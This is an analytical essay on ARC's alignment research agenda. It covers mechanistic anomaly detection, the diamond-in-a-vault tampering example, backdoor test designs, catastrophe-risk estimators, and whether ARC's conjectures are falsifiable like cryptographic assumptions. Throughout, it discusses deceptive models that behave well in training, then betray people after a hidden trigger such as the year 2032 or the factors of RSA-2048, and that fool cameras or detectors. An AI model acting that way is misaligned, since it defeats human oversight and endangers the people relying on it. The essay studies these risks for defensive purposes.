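A language model with ten billion parameters is about 300 million times larger than the 32-parameter model, but training is a greater obstacle than size. Cumulant methods do well on the random networks in Phase 2 of the contest, which have 16.8 million parameters, whereas no published ARC method matches sampling on a trained network with even a few hundred parameters.

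The successful methods also need a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a normal distribution. Developers have only examples of real text, a gap that Wu and colleagues list as a separate open problem. A deployed model generates text one word at a time and may run other programs as it does so. Hilton accepts that ARC's methods would have to handle all of this, and calls the prospect "scarily ambitious".

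## Would explaining good behaviour in training expose a new deceptive mechanism?

Even a complete explanation of a network would not catch a deceptive model unless someone had a way to use the explanation. One use is to estimate how often a catastrophe detector would raise an alarm, but that requires a detector. ARC's other proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, needs only a set of cases in which the model behaved well. It flags an input when the model's output looks normal but the model produces it for a different reason than in training. ARC's Mark Xu explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the anomaly is in the system's mechanism rather than its behaviour.

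### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Several cameras film the diamond, and an AI system predicts what they will show over the next hour. A developer could use these predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. But the predicted images are the same whether a plan keeps the diamond safe or tampers with the cameras so that it only looks safe.

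The method has four steps:

1. **Collect clean cases.** Gather situations in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there.
2. **Explain them.** Find an explanation π of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in these cases.
3. **Check each new case.** When the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, ask whether π accounts for this prediction.
4. **Flag the exceptions.** If π does not account for the prediction, treat the plan as possible tampering.

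Step 2 requires explaining why millions of pixels form a picture of the diamond, why the cameras agree with one another from different angles, and why the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. ARC wants an explanation in terms of the weights and the inputs. Saying that training made the model match reality is not enough, because this would be equally true of its predictions about tampering. If the model simulates physics, the explanation π might be that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms and into the cameras.

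Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The pictures stay the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so π no longer applies. This is true even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that we could define an action as not stealing the diamond if it keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

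Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this approach looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves are ordinary. A strange input should pass if the model handles it in the usual way.

The explanation has to be specific enough to separate the two mechanisms. ARC imagines a model with a single neuron that represents whether a person is in front of a camera. An explanation that relies on this neuron can distinguish cases where a real face is in front of the camera from cases where someone has rigged the camera to show one. ARC does not expect real networks to be so simple, but thinks the same reasoning applies to more complicated representations.

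The approach also assumes that some efficient program can distinguish good actions from bad ones. If none could, even after training on perfectly labelled examples, then in a sense the model itself could not detect its own tampering with the cameras. ARC had not established that such a program always exists.

### Which reasons count as normal?

If a few cases of tampering slip into the clean data, π will include tampering as one of the reasons the diamond appears safe. ARC proposes that the developer choose a limit ε larger than the share of these cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases could then be the full set of good reasons. A new case passes only if every such set accounts for it.

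For example, suppose the diamond appears safe for four reasons:

- Nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases).
- The AI locks the door on a thief (9.94%).
- The AI uses a rare but honest defence (0.05%).
- Someone tampers with the cameras (0.01%).

The first two reasons pass at every limit in the table below, because leaving either one out would leave too many cases unexplained.

| Limit ε | Rare honest defence | Tampering |
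|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.02% | Passes | Flagged |
| 0.005% | Passes | Passes |

The limit has to be above the true rate of tampering but below the rate of every honest reason, and the developer may not know either rate. ARC gives the example of a billion equally common honest reasons and a limit of one in a billion, which would make each honest reason as suspicious as tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, because the developer could lower the limit or ask the AI for plans that succeed for the various reasons in roughly the usual proportions.

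ARC concedes that the reasons in a real network will not divide so neatly. The method also depends on choosing whole mechanisms, because passing the test would mean nothing if we could choose a set of reasons that included or excluded any individual case we liked.

### A new mechanism, or the same deception as before?

Suppose a model behaves honestly throughout training but contains a tampering routine that first runs after release. The explanation π describes only the honest mechanism, so it does not account for the tampered pictures, and the detector flags them. The research note *MAD Agenda* argues that this is plausible because, if a model usually acts normally but later attempts a takeover, different mechanisms may be driving the two behaviours.

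A model that was deceptive all along is harder to detect. ARC describes a model trained to predict videos whose real aim is to create more paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it concludes that false predictions would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips. A true explanation of its good behaviour in training therefore includes the deception.

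David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts the betrayal would count as an anomaly. The model has always done whatever would best increase its long-term power, so it betrays people for the same reason it used to help them.

ARC's hope is that the detector can examine why the model's answers *vary*. In training, they vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. After deployment, they also vary because of its strategy. A small formula shows the difference. Let b be 1 if the model believes the diamond is safe and 0 if it does not, and let h be 1 if it decides to be honest and 0 if it decides to lie. It then reports

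y = hb + (1 − h)(1 − b)

where y = 1 means "safe". In training h is always 1, so y = b. After deployment the model sees a theft (b = 0) and lies about it (h = 0), so it still reports y = 1. If π is that the report follows the belief, it predicts a report of 0, and the detector notices the mismatch. But if π is that the model reports whatever serves its aim, it covers the lie too, and nothing looks new.

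Both explanations are true of the training data. Whether the detector catches the lie depends on how finely π separates the model's reasons, and Matolcsi says ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm that would settle this.

He adds that a deceptive model might already have done small harmful things during training without anyone noticing. These would then be part of its normal behaviour, like the tampering that passes in the last row of the table.

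If the detector flagged a betrayal, ARC would shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged input. ARC accepts that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people cannot judge the flagged case.

### False alarms from honest surprises

If nobody in the training data tried to steal the diamond, any defence against a thief is a new reason for the diamond to remain on camera. ARC acknowledges that its detector might flag a clever defence just as it would flag tampering.

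In Matolcsi's example, a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and an AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He found it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as normal and still flag tampered cameras. He expected constant false alarms, even when a thief used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. He was not sure this disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm to argue about.

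False alarms are less of a problem if people can review every flagged case. ARC also suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, that one fact explains the normal readings from both the camera and the plate. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could therefore trace both readings back to their common cause. That cause is the diamond being safe, both on an ordinary night and when a new defence protects it, but in a case of tampering it is the thief's decision to hide the theft. ARC set the idea aside until it had explanations to try it on.

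Matolcsi describes a later version, which relies on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If we delete half of an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will agree that it is gone. If we delete half of a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. He likes the idea but sees several problems:

- **Too many combinations.** A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets, and the number doubles with each extra action. He expects that an efficient search could probably deal with this.
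- **Delegated tampering.** If the AI hires people to do the tampering, deleting the order to hire them removes all the tampering at once.
- **Thieves who attack cameras.** An honest AI might have to defend the cameras as well as the diamond. Deleting half of its defence would leave some cameras exposed, so its plan would look like tampering.

ARC recognised the last problem as a weakness and had no solution.

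ARC also studied a simpler problem with a clear definition of an anomaly. Developers have a slow, trustworthy model T and train a faster model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from T's, and the detector has to flag it in about the time U takes, without running T. Matolcsi doubts that the clear definition helps much. T could be a chess program that searches every possible line of play, and U a neural network that usually picks the same move. He cannot imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to parts of the search.

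### Facts without a deeper explanation

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its agenda. He then wrote three posts about the agenda's obstacles, and ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. He gives ARC's ambitious plan about a 0% chance of success, and says his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%.

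Matolcsi worried most about *empirical regularities*, which are patterns that a model learns from data and that have no deeper explanation inside the model. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, writes "Obama" after "Barack". American history explains why the two words go together, but nothing in GPT-2's weights does. ARC therefore has to accept some facts without explanation. But it also needs a principled way to rule out accepting "the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" as one of them, because doing so could leave deception undetected.

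While Matolcsi was there, ARC planned to use a scoring function to rate how important each fact was to explain, rather than draw a sharp line. A search program would then build the explanation piece by piece until it ran out of computing time. Matolcsi saw no way to make such a program use its limited capacity on the right facts. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would normally count as better, but a program searching for it might use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception.

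ARC answered that an explanation only needs to contain as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise. He thinks the question of what a network "understands" makes no sense for ARC's tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list.

A further difficulty is that when a model solves problems with a Python interpreter or a search engine, its success depends partly on facts that are not in its weights.

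Other people and AI systems are an even harder case, because we usually explain what they do by their goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. But "the AI is competent, and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond" describes both an honest AI guard and one that tampers with the cameras. If the guard builds another AI or hires people, explaining their work may require similar statements about their goals.

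Matolcsi also doubts that every mathematical truth has a short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture is that whenever n is a multiple of four, there is an n × n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. He concludes that ARC must hold that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found.

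One ARC researcher replied in 2025 that false alarms and empirical regularities were among the objections that worried him most. He first hoped ARC could put off the problem of empirical regularities, but later agreed that every realistic application to alignment would face it, because the relevant models learn from real data.

### ARC's reply in 2026

In 2026 a researcher who had just returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, answered Matolcsi with a bolder position. ARC now wants to explain *everything* that happens in a purely computational system, and takes facts as given only when they concern data from an unknown source.

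ARC was previously willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The returning researcher says this was scary because "the model tells the truth" might then count as a brute fact too. ARC now thinks a mechanistic estimator should be able to work out how much a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent falls when the program loses its queen.

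He thinks this change removes most of the problem of dividing limited capacity among facts. The explanation π now has the role it plays in the matching sampling principle, so it describes all the structure the model has learned instead of just chosen behaviours. The estimator G handles the endless unstructured details by using more computing time on a question, so π does not have to list them. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need up to n more bits of advice.

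ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn. It would represent them the way machine learning does now, and would aim to learn everything about the environment that it needs to predict the model's loss. The returning researcher expects this to cover at least everything the model could have learned about the environment. "The calculator gives correct answers" would be one such fact. For the model that hasn't learned about gravity, "apples fall" and "the Moon orbits the Earth" could be two separate facts.

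"The model always behaves nicely" would not qualify, because ARC prefers the simplest facts that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up only a tiny part of a model's parameters. A statement about everything a particular model M does is about as complicated as M itself, which could be around 16 trillion bits for a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. No learning method that favours simple hypotheses would conclude that the data came from a source that picks situations at random and throws away any in which M would misbehave.

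The returning researcher agrees with Matolcsi that if an AI builds a second AI, both the first AI and its developers may be unsure whether the second is aligned. ARC plans to give automated researchers the same alignment methods it gives human researchers, but he does not promise that every later system will be aligned.

### Does the reply work in both cases?

The reply answers Matolcsi's objection about brute facts for a mechanism that first acts after training. If π included the model's nice behaviour only as a brute fact, a detector would have no normal mechanism to compare with the new one. A complete π would include the normal mechanism. But the reply does not reduce false alarms, since an honest defence that never appeared in training would still be new.

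If the model was deceptive from the start, a complete π would include the reason it behaved well, such as that it expected to be tested. An anomaly detector might still detect nothing new when the model's behaviour changed, but G could use π to predict the change. *Returning to ARC* claims that someone who understood why a model's predictions were good in training could predict when they would get worse, such as when the model is honest only while it thinks it is in training. Whether the mechanism is new doesn't matter on this approach, because G estimates what the mechanism will do.

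In the discussion under that post, ARC explained how this would work for a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. G would never label the program as not trying, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in the games where it wasn't trying. For a takeover attempt, G could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the attempt begins.

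This question would not work if the model could also fool the investigators. ARC suggests asking what people would find if they first shut down all the AI systems and then investigated at the most revealing moment, though it calls even this "far from bulletproof".

For G to give a useful warning, π must also contain the deception. In the discussion of Matolcsi's posts, one commenter argued that it would, provided that the search for explanations mirrored training. The search would then treat as basic only what the model had learned as basic, and a deceptive model works out its good behaviour from its aims. A sceptic replied that deception may not be relevant to a model's performance, so a search favouring simple explanations of performance might never explain the deception. ARC's new position avoids this objection only if π captures *all* the learned structure.

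ARC would also need to distinguish facts about the data from facts about the model. Training text contains many polite assistants, so "assistants in this text behave nicely" is a simple fact about the data that does not mention M. ARC could safely accept it if π still had to show how M's weights produce nice behaviour. But if π included the assumption that M imitates those assistants, it would leave out the mechanism that ARC needs to see.

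The explanation would still require facts about the world even if a generator network supplied the inputs, as the matching sampling principle allows. The generator would have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain its behaviour too.

The developer also has to define what they want to know about. It is easy to define whether a diamond appears on camera, but not whether there is one in the vault. ARC's idea is to identify the real diamond as whatever causes the usual pattern of camera images. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC calls this the main philosophically tangled part of the plan and admits that its account is far from complete.

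### Tests in which the mechanism is known

ARC has proposed several experiments in which researchers would know the real mechanism and could measure how often a detector identified it. In the simplest, researchers give a model a backdoor by training it to do a task on clean data and to give very large outputs on a second set of inputs. The detector is given only the clean data and must recognise when a large output comes from the backdoor. The test is harder if the defender must commit to a method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. ARC wrote that reliable success in this harder version would be meaningful evidence that people can tell a model's mechanisms apart. But ARC's later backdoor theorem is a reason not to expect an efficient defender to succeed on every circuit.

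Other proposed tests use mechanisms that are less artificial:

- **Wrong answers in a story.** A language model writes a character who gets a factual question wrong. The detector learns from cases in which the model didn't know the answer, and has to spot cases in which the model thinks the *character* wouldn't know it or would lie.
- **A robot and a robber.** A robot moves rocks and a diamond around a grid watched by two cameras, with a pressure plate under the diamond. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The detector has to distinguish a diamond that stayed in place from rocks of the right colour and weight that fool the sensors.
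- **Gliders in the Game of Life.** Two sensors sit on a grid of 100 × 100 cells. In training, whenever the second sensor is triggered exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because a single moving pattern, called a glider, has passed over both. The detector has to notice when two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing.

In all these tests, the behaviour has an ordinary cause in the clean data, and a new mechanism produces it later. None of them includes a model that behaved well in the clean data *because* it was deceptive. So even a detector that got every case right would not answer Matolcsi's objection that a betrayal can have the same cause as the earlier good behaviour. To test that, researchers could train a model to behave well only when it expects to be checked, train the detector only on that model's good behaviour, and see whether the detector flags the model once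 it stops expecting checks.

ARC's method needs an explanation of the trained network before it can flag anything, and ARC cannot yet explain even all of the tiny AlgZoo models. Researchers can test less demanding detectors sooner, such as ones that measure how unusual a network's internal values are. A high detection rate would show that the mechanisms in the test produced distinguishable internal values. It would be weaker evidence that the detector could catch a deceptive model whose internal computations are much the same before and after it turns against its developers.

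## Would undetected deception violate any of these conjectures?

A security reduction for alignment would show that if a training process kept producing deceptive models that pass an inspection based on explanations, one of ARC's conjectures would be false. ARC's published accounts of the no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle do not include such a reduction, so the two attempts below are our own, and neither gives the guarantee we want.

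### Starting from the no-coincidence conjecture

Deception would contradict the no-coincidence conjecture only if it produced a circuit that has property P but for which the verifier V rejects every explanation.

Suppose a deceptive model behaves well on a million test inputs. This would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random network, but Matolcsi explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a deceptive model would do this because it is seeking power and behaving well in tests is a good way to get it. Gowers's principle requires only that a reason exists, so this deception would not violate it.

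Another problem is that property P concerns a circuit's inputs and outputs, not a model's motives. We can partly get around this with the construction C′ from ARC's proof that checking property P is coNP-hard. Let C be a circuit that reads a description of a situation and returns 1 if the model's response would be catastrophic. Then C′ has property P exactly when no situation leads the model to cause a catastrophe. If the model would betray people catastrophically in some situation, C′ lacks property P, whatever the model's motives.

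But the conjecture can still be true if this model passes the inspection, because the Alignment Research Center allows V to accept circuits that lack property P as long as it rarely does so for *random* circuits. V can even accept every circuit of the form C′, so an inspection that relied on V might pass every model, safe or deceptive.

A reduction needs a limit on how often V wrongly accepts the circuits that come out of training. The 100% version of the conjecture provides one by forbidding all wrong acceptances, but it is equivalent to NP = coNP.

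### Starting from the train-and-explain version

The train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle looks more promising because it is about training. It says that for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that uses comparable computation and whose explanations let an estimator G match random sampling. ARC fixes G before choosing T, so the same G has to work for every training process, including one designed to produce networks for which G's estimates are wrong. Cryptographers similarly assume that the attacker knows how the cipher works.

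Suppose the network combines a situation generator, the model, and a catastrophe detector, so that its average output p is the probability of a catastrophe. In our inspection, the developer runs E alongside training, uses G to estimate p, and rejects the model if the estimate is too high.

If a dangerous model passes, G's estimate was too low. This contradicts the principle only if the error is larger than the principle allows. An output that is always 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p). If we ignore the averages over contexts and training runs for now, the principle gives G time for about 1/ε² runs of the network and requires

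(estimate − p)² ≤ ε² × p(1 − p)

For small p, the error can therefore be as large as about ε√p. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of p², which satisfies the bound when p is at most about ε². So G can estimate the risk as 0 and still satisfy the bound until its budget reaches about 1/p runs.

### One catastrophe in a billion

Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose that one test situation in a billion convincingly appears to come from 2032, and that the model causes a catastrophe in exactly those situations. Then p = 10⁻⁹, and the formulas above give these figures:

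| Budget in runs of the network | Largest error the bound allows | Can G answer 0? | Chance that sampling finds a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 316 times p | Yes | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 32 times p | Yes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | About p | Borderline | 63% |
| 4 billion | Half of p | No | 98% |
| 100 billion | A tenth of p | No | Almost 100% |

With slightly more than a billion runs, the bound rules out an answer of 0 but allows one barely above 0. G needs a budget of four billion runs for the principle to guarantee that it reports at least half the true risk. Each run also includes the detector, which the Alignment Research Center says might take much longer to run than the model. If the detector takes 1,000 times as long, four billion runs take as long as about four trillion runs of the model alone.

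With smaller budgets, the principle does not even guarantee that a more dangerous model gets a higher estimate. With 10,000 runs, a model with p = 10⁻¹² could get an estimate of 10⁻⁸ while the 2032 model gets 0. Hilton argues that such rare failures matter because a change in the inputs can make them common. The 2032 model's probability of causing a catastrophe would rise from one in a billion to nearly 1 when 2032 arrived.

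With a large enough budget, we can write a reduction that works. Let p̄ be the average catastrophe rate of the models that T produces. Let δ be the share of training runs that yield a model with a rate of at least p₀ but an estimate below p₀/2. Each of these runs has a squared error of more than p₀²/4, so the average squared error is at least δp₀²/4. The principle requires the average to be no more than ε²p̄, which gives

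δ ≤ 4ε²p̄ / p₀²

For example, if p̄ and p₀ are both 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 400 billion runs, at most 1% of training runs can produce a dangerous model that passes. The train-and-explain version would be false if some training process exceeded this limit no matter which mechanistic estimator and explaining algorithm the developer used.

However, the developer can get the same protection without the conjecture or any other unproven assumption by running each model 400 billion times, because random sampling satisfies the same error bound. The principle adds only that G must be mechanistic, and our reduction can't use this requirement because "mechanistic" has no definition.

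The principle does not include ARC's hope of doing much better than sampling on trained networks. *Returning to ARC* makes the bolder conjecture that, for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method as the computing budget grows. Even if this were true, a developer would not know how much computation G needs to detect a risk of one in a billion. A reduction would need an explicit bound, such as a guarantee that the estimate is within a factor of two of the true risk after a million runs.

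### A detector that the model cannot fool

Even an explicit bound would not be enough, because G estimates how often the *detector* reports a catastrophe. If the model fools the detector every time, the correct estimate is 0 even though catastrophes still happen.

Matolcsi says that ARC often assumed there was a detector that was reliable but too slow to use on every output. For example, an older, weaker model that developers trust might reliably judge a stronger model's actions if it had enough time to think through each one. ARC mostly hoped to start with this assumption and do without it later. Matolcsi points out that relying on the older model also means assuming that it remains trustworthy when many copies of it deliberate for a very long time.

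We can make the premise precise by choosing a particular program as the detector and defining a catastrophe as anything it flags. A reduction could then proceed, but its result would cover only what the program flags. No conjecture about circuits or networks can establish whether the program flags everything people would consider a catastrophe, because that depends on facts about the world.

### Inputs that include the trigger

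The estimate also depends on which situations the generator produces. If none of them resembles 2032, the 2032 model has p = 0 and even a perfect estimator will estimate zero risk. If the developer makes 1% of the situations resemble 2032, p rises to 0.01, and 400 runs are enough to guarantee an estimate of at least half the true risk. Ordinary sampling would also find the problem easily. So the developer's main difficulty in this example is thinking of the trigger.

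ARC's proposed training scheme is meant to solve this by training the model against an opponent. The opponent adjusts the distribution of inputs to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while training adjusts the model to make them less likely. With a good estimator, the opponent would only need to find a distribution on which the estimated risk is high, not an actual catastrophe. This is part of what *Returning to ARC* means by a training objective that captures how a model would behave in conditions nobody can sample in the lab.

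Some triggers are extremely hard to include. ARC's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication, but a random 1,024-bit guess has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them. The hardness of factoring, which protects Rabin's cipher, would also protect the deceptive model.

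ARC therefore wants to allow distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from, such as "situations that contain the factors of RSA-2048". An estimator might work from this description without the factors. But in the matching sampling principle, a network generates the situations from random bits. Applying the principle to this trigger would require a generator that outputs the factors, which nobody knows how to build.

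The premise requires the distribution to give a total probability of at least p₀ to situations in which the model would cause a catastrophe. This is easy to state precisely but much harder to check, because the developer doesn't know which situations those are. In a reply to Matolcsi, one ARC researcher said that one of the objections that worried him most was that tiny estimates get "lost in the noise".

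### A guarantee for the model in question

The train-and-explain version limits the error only on average over training runs, so G could be badly wrong about a few models. Suppose one training run in a million yields a deceptive model that causes a catastrophe on 1% of inputs, and the detector also raises an alarm on 0.01% of the inputs to every other model. If G outputs 0 for the deceptive model and the exact value for all the others, its average squared error is 10⁻¹⁰. The average variance is about 10⁻⁴, so the principle allows this mistake for budgets of up to about a million runs.

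Yet 500 ordinary test runs would expose the deceptive model about 99% of the time. In this respect, the principle gives a weaker guarantee than sampling, because sampling's error bound holds for each model separately. Wu and colleagues' theorems for wide random networks have the same limitation, because they bound only the average error over random weights.

A stronger version could require G to be accurate for at least 99.9% of training runs, in the situations the developer cares about. Researchers could test this on small networks. Developers would also have to select models carefully, because someone who trained a thousand models and released the one with the lowest estimate would be more likely to choose a model that G had underestimated.

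A further difficulty is that ARC plans to train the model to lower G's estimate. Under the principle, each training process T has an explaining algorithm E. If T starts using E's explanations to adjust the model, it becomes a different process, T′. The principle implies that some explaining algorithm works for T′, but it might not be E. A reduction for ARC's full plan would therefore need an explaining algorithm that stays accurate when training uses its explanations.

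### A formal account of "the same reason"

If the model might be able to fool the catastrophe detector C, the reduction needs a way to catch this. ARC proposes combining C with an anomaly detector A, which outputs 1 when C reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise the average of max{C, A}, so the model would get a good score only when C found nothing wrong for the usual reason. ARC would try to make C robust enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately working out how.

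Of the four premises, this is the furthest from a precise statement. To use it in a proof, we would need to define "the usual reason". As the debate over anomaly detection showed, a vague enough description of a deceptive model's reasons covers both its honest answers and its later lies. One Alignment Research Center researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work.

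False alarms would also make rare catastrophes harder to detect. Suppose A flags one honest output in a thousand, and one situation in a billion involves tampering that A catches but C misses. The tampering raises the average of max{C, A} from 0.001 to 0.001000001. The false alarms raise the variance from about 10⁻⁹ to about 0.001, so the budget that guarantees an error of at most half the tampering rate rises from four billion runs to about 4 × 10¹⁵.

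### The strongest claim that survives

If we assume a reliable detector, we can leave out the account of "the same reason". We can then state a conditional guarantee. Choose a detector, a distribution of situations and a danger level p₀, and suppose that:

1. The detector flags every catastrophe.
2. Every deceptive model that T produces would cause a catastrophe in at least a share p₀ of the situations.
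3. For all but a share δ of training runs, G's estimate is within a factor of two of the rate at which the detector raises an alarm, and G needs far less computation than 1/p₀ runs of the network.

If the developer rejects every model with an estimate of at least p₀/2, at most a fraction δ of training runs can produce a deceptive model that passes. This is because a deceptive model has a true rate of at least p₀, so G's estimate for it is at least p₀/2 except in at most a fraction δ of training runs.

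With p₀ = 10⁻⁹, a budget of a million runs and δ = 0.001, the guarantee would be very useful. The inspection would need about 4,000 times less computation than the four billion runs in the table, and at most one training run in a thousand could produce a deceptive model that passed. The third premise would be false if the first two held and a training process still produced undetected deceptive models more often than this, no matter which explaining algorithm the developer used with a comparable amount of computation.

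But the third premise is much stronger than the matching sampling principle, and it comes close to assuming that G will notice the deception. Most of the proof for Rabin's cipher shows how to turn a square root into a factor of N, whereas here the premises leave almost nothing to prove. A more informative reduction would derive the third premise from a simpler claim, for example that whenever a training process can build a mechanism for planning a betrayal, an explaining algorithm that uses about as much compute can record it. To make that claim precise, ARC would have to define what it means to record a mechanism well enough for G to use it.

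## Are these conjectures external and falsifiable in the way cryptographic assumptions are?

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), the cryptographer Moni Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who has designed a new signature scheme, a method for proving who wrote a message. When Bob asks what its security depends on, Alice says she assumes nobody can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Bob should then ask whether this is any weaker than assuming that her scheme is secure. A security proof based on this assumption could be correct and still give users no new reason to trust the scheme.

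An assumption is external if we can state its underlying mathematical problem without mentioning the system that relies on it, as we can with factoring. Goldwasser and Kalai wrote their 2015 paper because cryptographers were introducing many new assumptions, some hard to separate from the schemes that relied on them. They warned that the field could lose credibility if it had no standards for accepting assumptions.

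The no-coincidence conjecture passes this test because it concerns only circuits and verifiers. The matching sampling principle mostly passes too. One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests dividing its average-case form among specialists, with one academic working on transformers, another on Turing machines and a third on a function from condensed matter physics. But an outsider who built an estimator would still have to ask ARC whether it counted as "mechanistic".

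The premise that would protect a developer compares worst with cryptographic assumptions. The conditional guarantee in the previous section assumes that, for nearly all training runs, the estimator G comes within a factor of two of the true alarm rate. This is a claim about the inspection itself, so it has the same weakness as Alice's assumption.

### Falsifying an assumption by public challenge

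A security proof shows that either the system is secure or the assumption is false. Naor points out that this is little help if nobody could demonstrate that the assumption is false. He therefore classifies assumptions by how easily people could check a refutation.

His method is to publish a challenge, a randomly generated problem that someone could solve if the assumption were false and whose solution anyone can check. For factoring, the problem is a large number and the solution is its two prime factors, which people can check by multiplying them. RSA-2048, the number in ARC's example of a hidden trigger, comes from a public list of such challenges.

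Publishing one number is not enough, because an attacker who can factor only one product in a million might violate the assumption but would almost certainly fail on that number. Naor's solution is to publish a hash function, which assigns a short code to every number, and a target code. The attacker can then try a huge number of products of two primes of the right size whose codes match the target, and submit one that it can factor. The challenge stays short and easy to check.

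Lattice problems also make good challenges. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two points unusually close together. Miklós Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork showed how to convert certain hard lattice problems into random ones, so a method that solves the random problems would also solve the hard ones.

Naor defines three grades, where ε is the success rate that an attacker must exceed to violate the assumption:

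- **Efficiently falsifiable.** The challenge is short and quick to check even if ε is tiny. Factoring and the lattice problems belong here.
- **Falsifiable.** The size of the challenge and the time to check it can grow as a power of 1/ε. Naor places the RSA assumption here.
- **Somewhat falsifiable.** The checker may have to run the attacker's own program. The claim that a particular signature scheme is secure is usually of this kind, because the attacker can ask for signatures on messages of their choice before attempting a forgery.

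### Why no single algorithm refutes the no-coincidence conjecture

A single efficient factoring algorithm would refute the assumption that none exists. ARC's conjecture is that some efficient verifier succeeds, so the failure of one verifier would not refute it. A refutation would require a proof that every efficient verifier fails, which would also prove NP ≠ coNP.

The conjecture also doesn't specify its polynomial limits. If a critic found circuits whose explanations had to be |C|² bits long, a supporter could raise the limit to |C|³. Naor avoids this by stating assumptions with specific limits on the size of the problem, the attacker's time and the chance of success.

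The conjecture would also be hard to confirm, because no experiment can show that a verifier accepts *every* circuit with property P. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect a proof either, but thinks researchers could realistically find a specific verifier that probably works.

NP ≠ coNP doesn't pass Naor's test either. If it were false, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, but people might not be able to find those certificates, and so might not be able to solve any challenge. NP ≠ coNP is still a standard assumption in complexity theory, so a conjecture can be worth studying without being a good basis for security.

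A related assumption does pass, but it is bad news for ARC if true. Suppose an efficient sampler produces only circuits with property P. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these circuits from random ones. Naor's challenge for pseudorandom generators could be used to test this. The organiser publishes 10,000 pairs, each with one random circuit and one from the sampler, and asks people to say which is which. Guessing gets about 5,000 right, so a score of 5,500 would refute the assumption. The organiser has to keep the answers secret, which Naor admits departs from his definition.

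If this assumption is true, no efficient algorithm can find explanations for the sampler's circuits (see the section on obfuscation), but ARC's conjecture could still hold.

### Testing one verifier

ARC could make its claim easier to test by proposing a specific verifier V and stating exact limits on its running time and the length of explanations, along with the smallest n to which the claim applies. V could then fail in two ways, one much easier to demonstrate than the other.

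**V accepts too many random circuits.** The two sides generate 10,000 random circuits from public random numbers, so neither can choose them. A critic then publishes explanations for 200 of the circuits, and anyone can run V to confirm that it accepts them. If V met the 99% condition, only about 100 of the circuits would have acceptable explanations, and the chance of 200 or more having them would be less than one in 10¹⁵.

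The critic has to find the explanations, so the challenge would go unsolved if V accepted too many circuits only because of explanations that exist but that nobody can find. This might happen, but for some verifiers a proof can show that V doesn't accept too many. The compression verifier described earlier, for example, provably accepts fewer than one random circuit in 128, which meets the condition.

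To show that V rejects a circuit C with property P, the critic has to show that no relevant input gives a hit and that no explanation makes V accept. Both are coNP statements. A single hit would disprove the first and a single accepted explanation would disprove the second, but there may be no short proof of either.

Suppose a critic believes that the compression verifier wrongly rejects a circuit with n = 16. Confirming property P takes 2³² runs, about 4.3 billion, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. But V accepts any sufficiently short program that prints C within the time limit, so the critic also has to show that no such program exists. The circuit's uniform code is about 92,700 bits long, which leaves roughly 2⁹²⁷⁰⁰ programs to try. At n = 40, even confirming property P would take about 10²⁴ runs.

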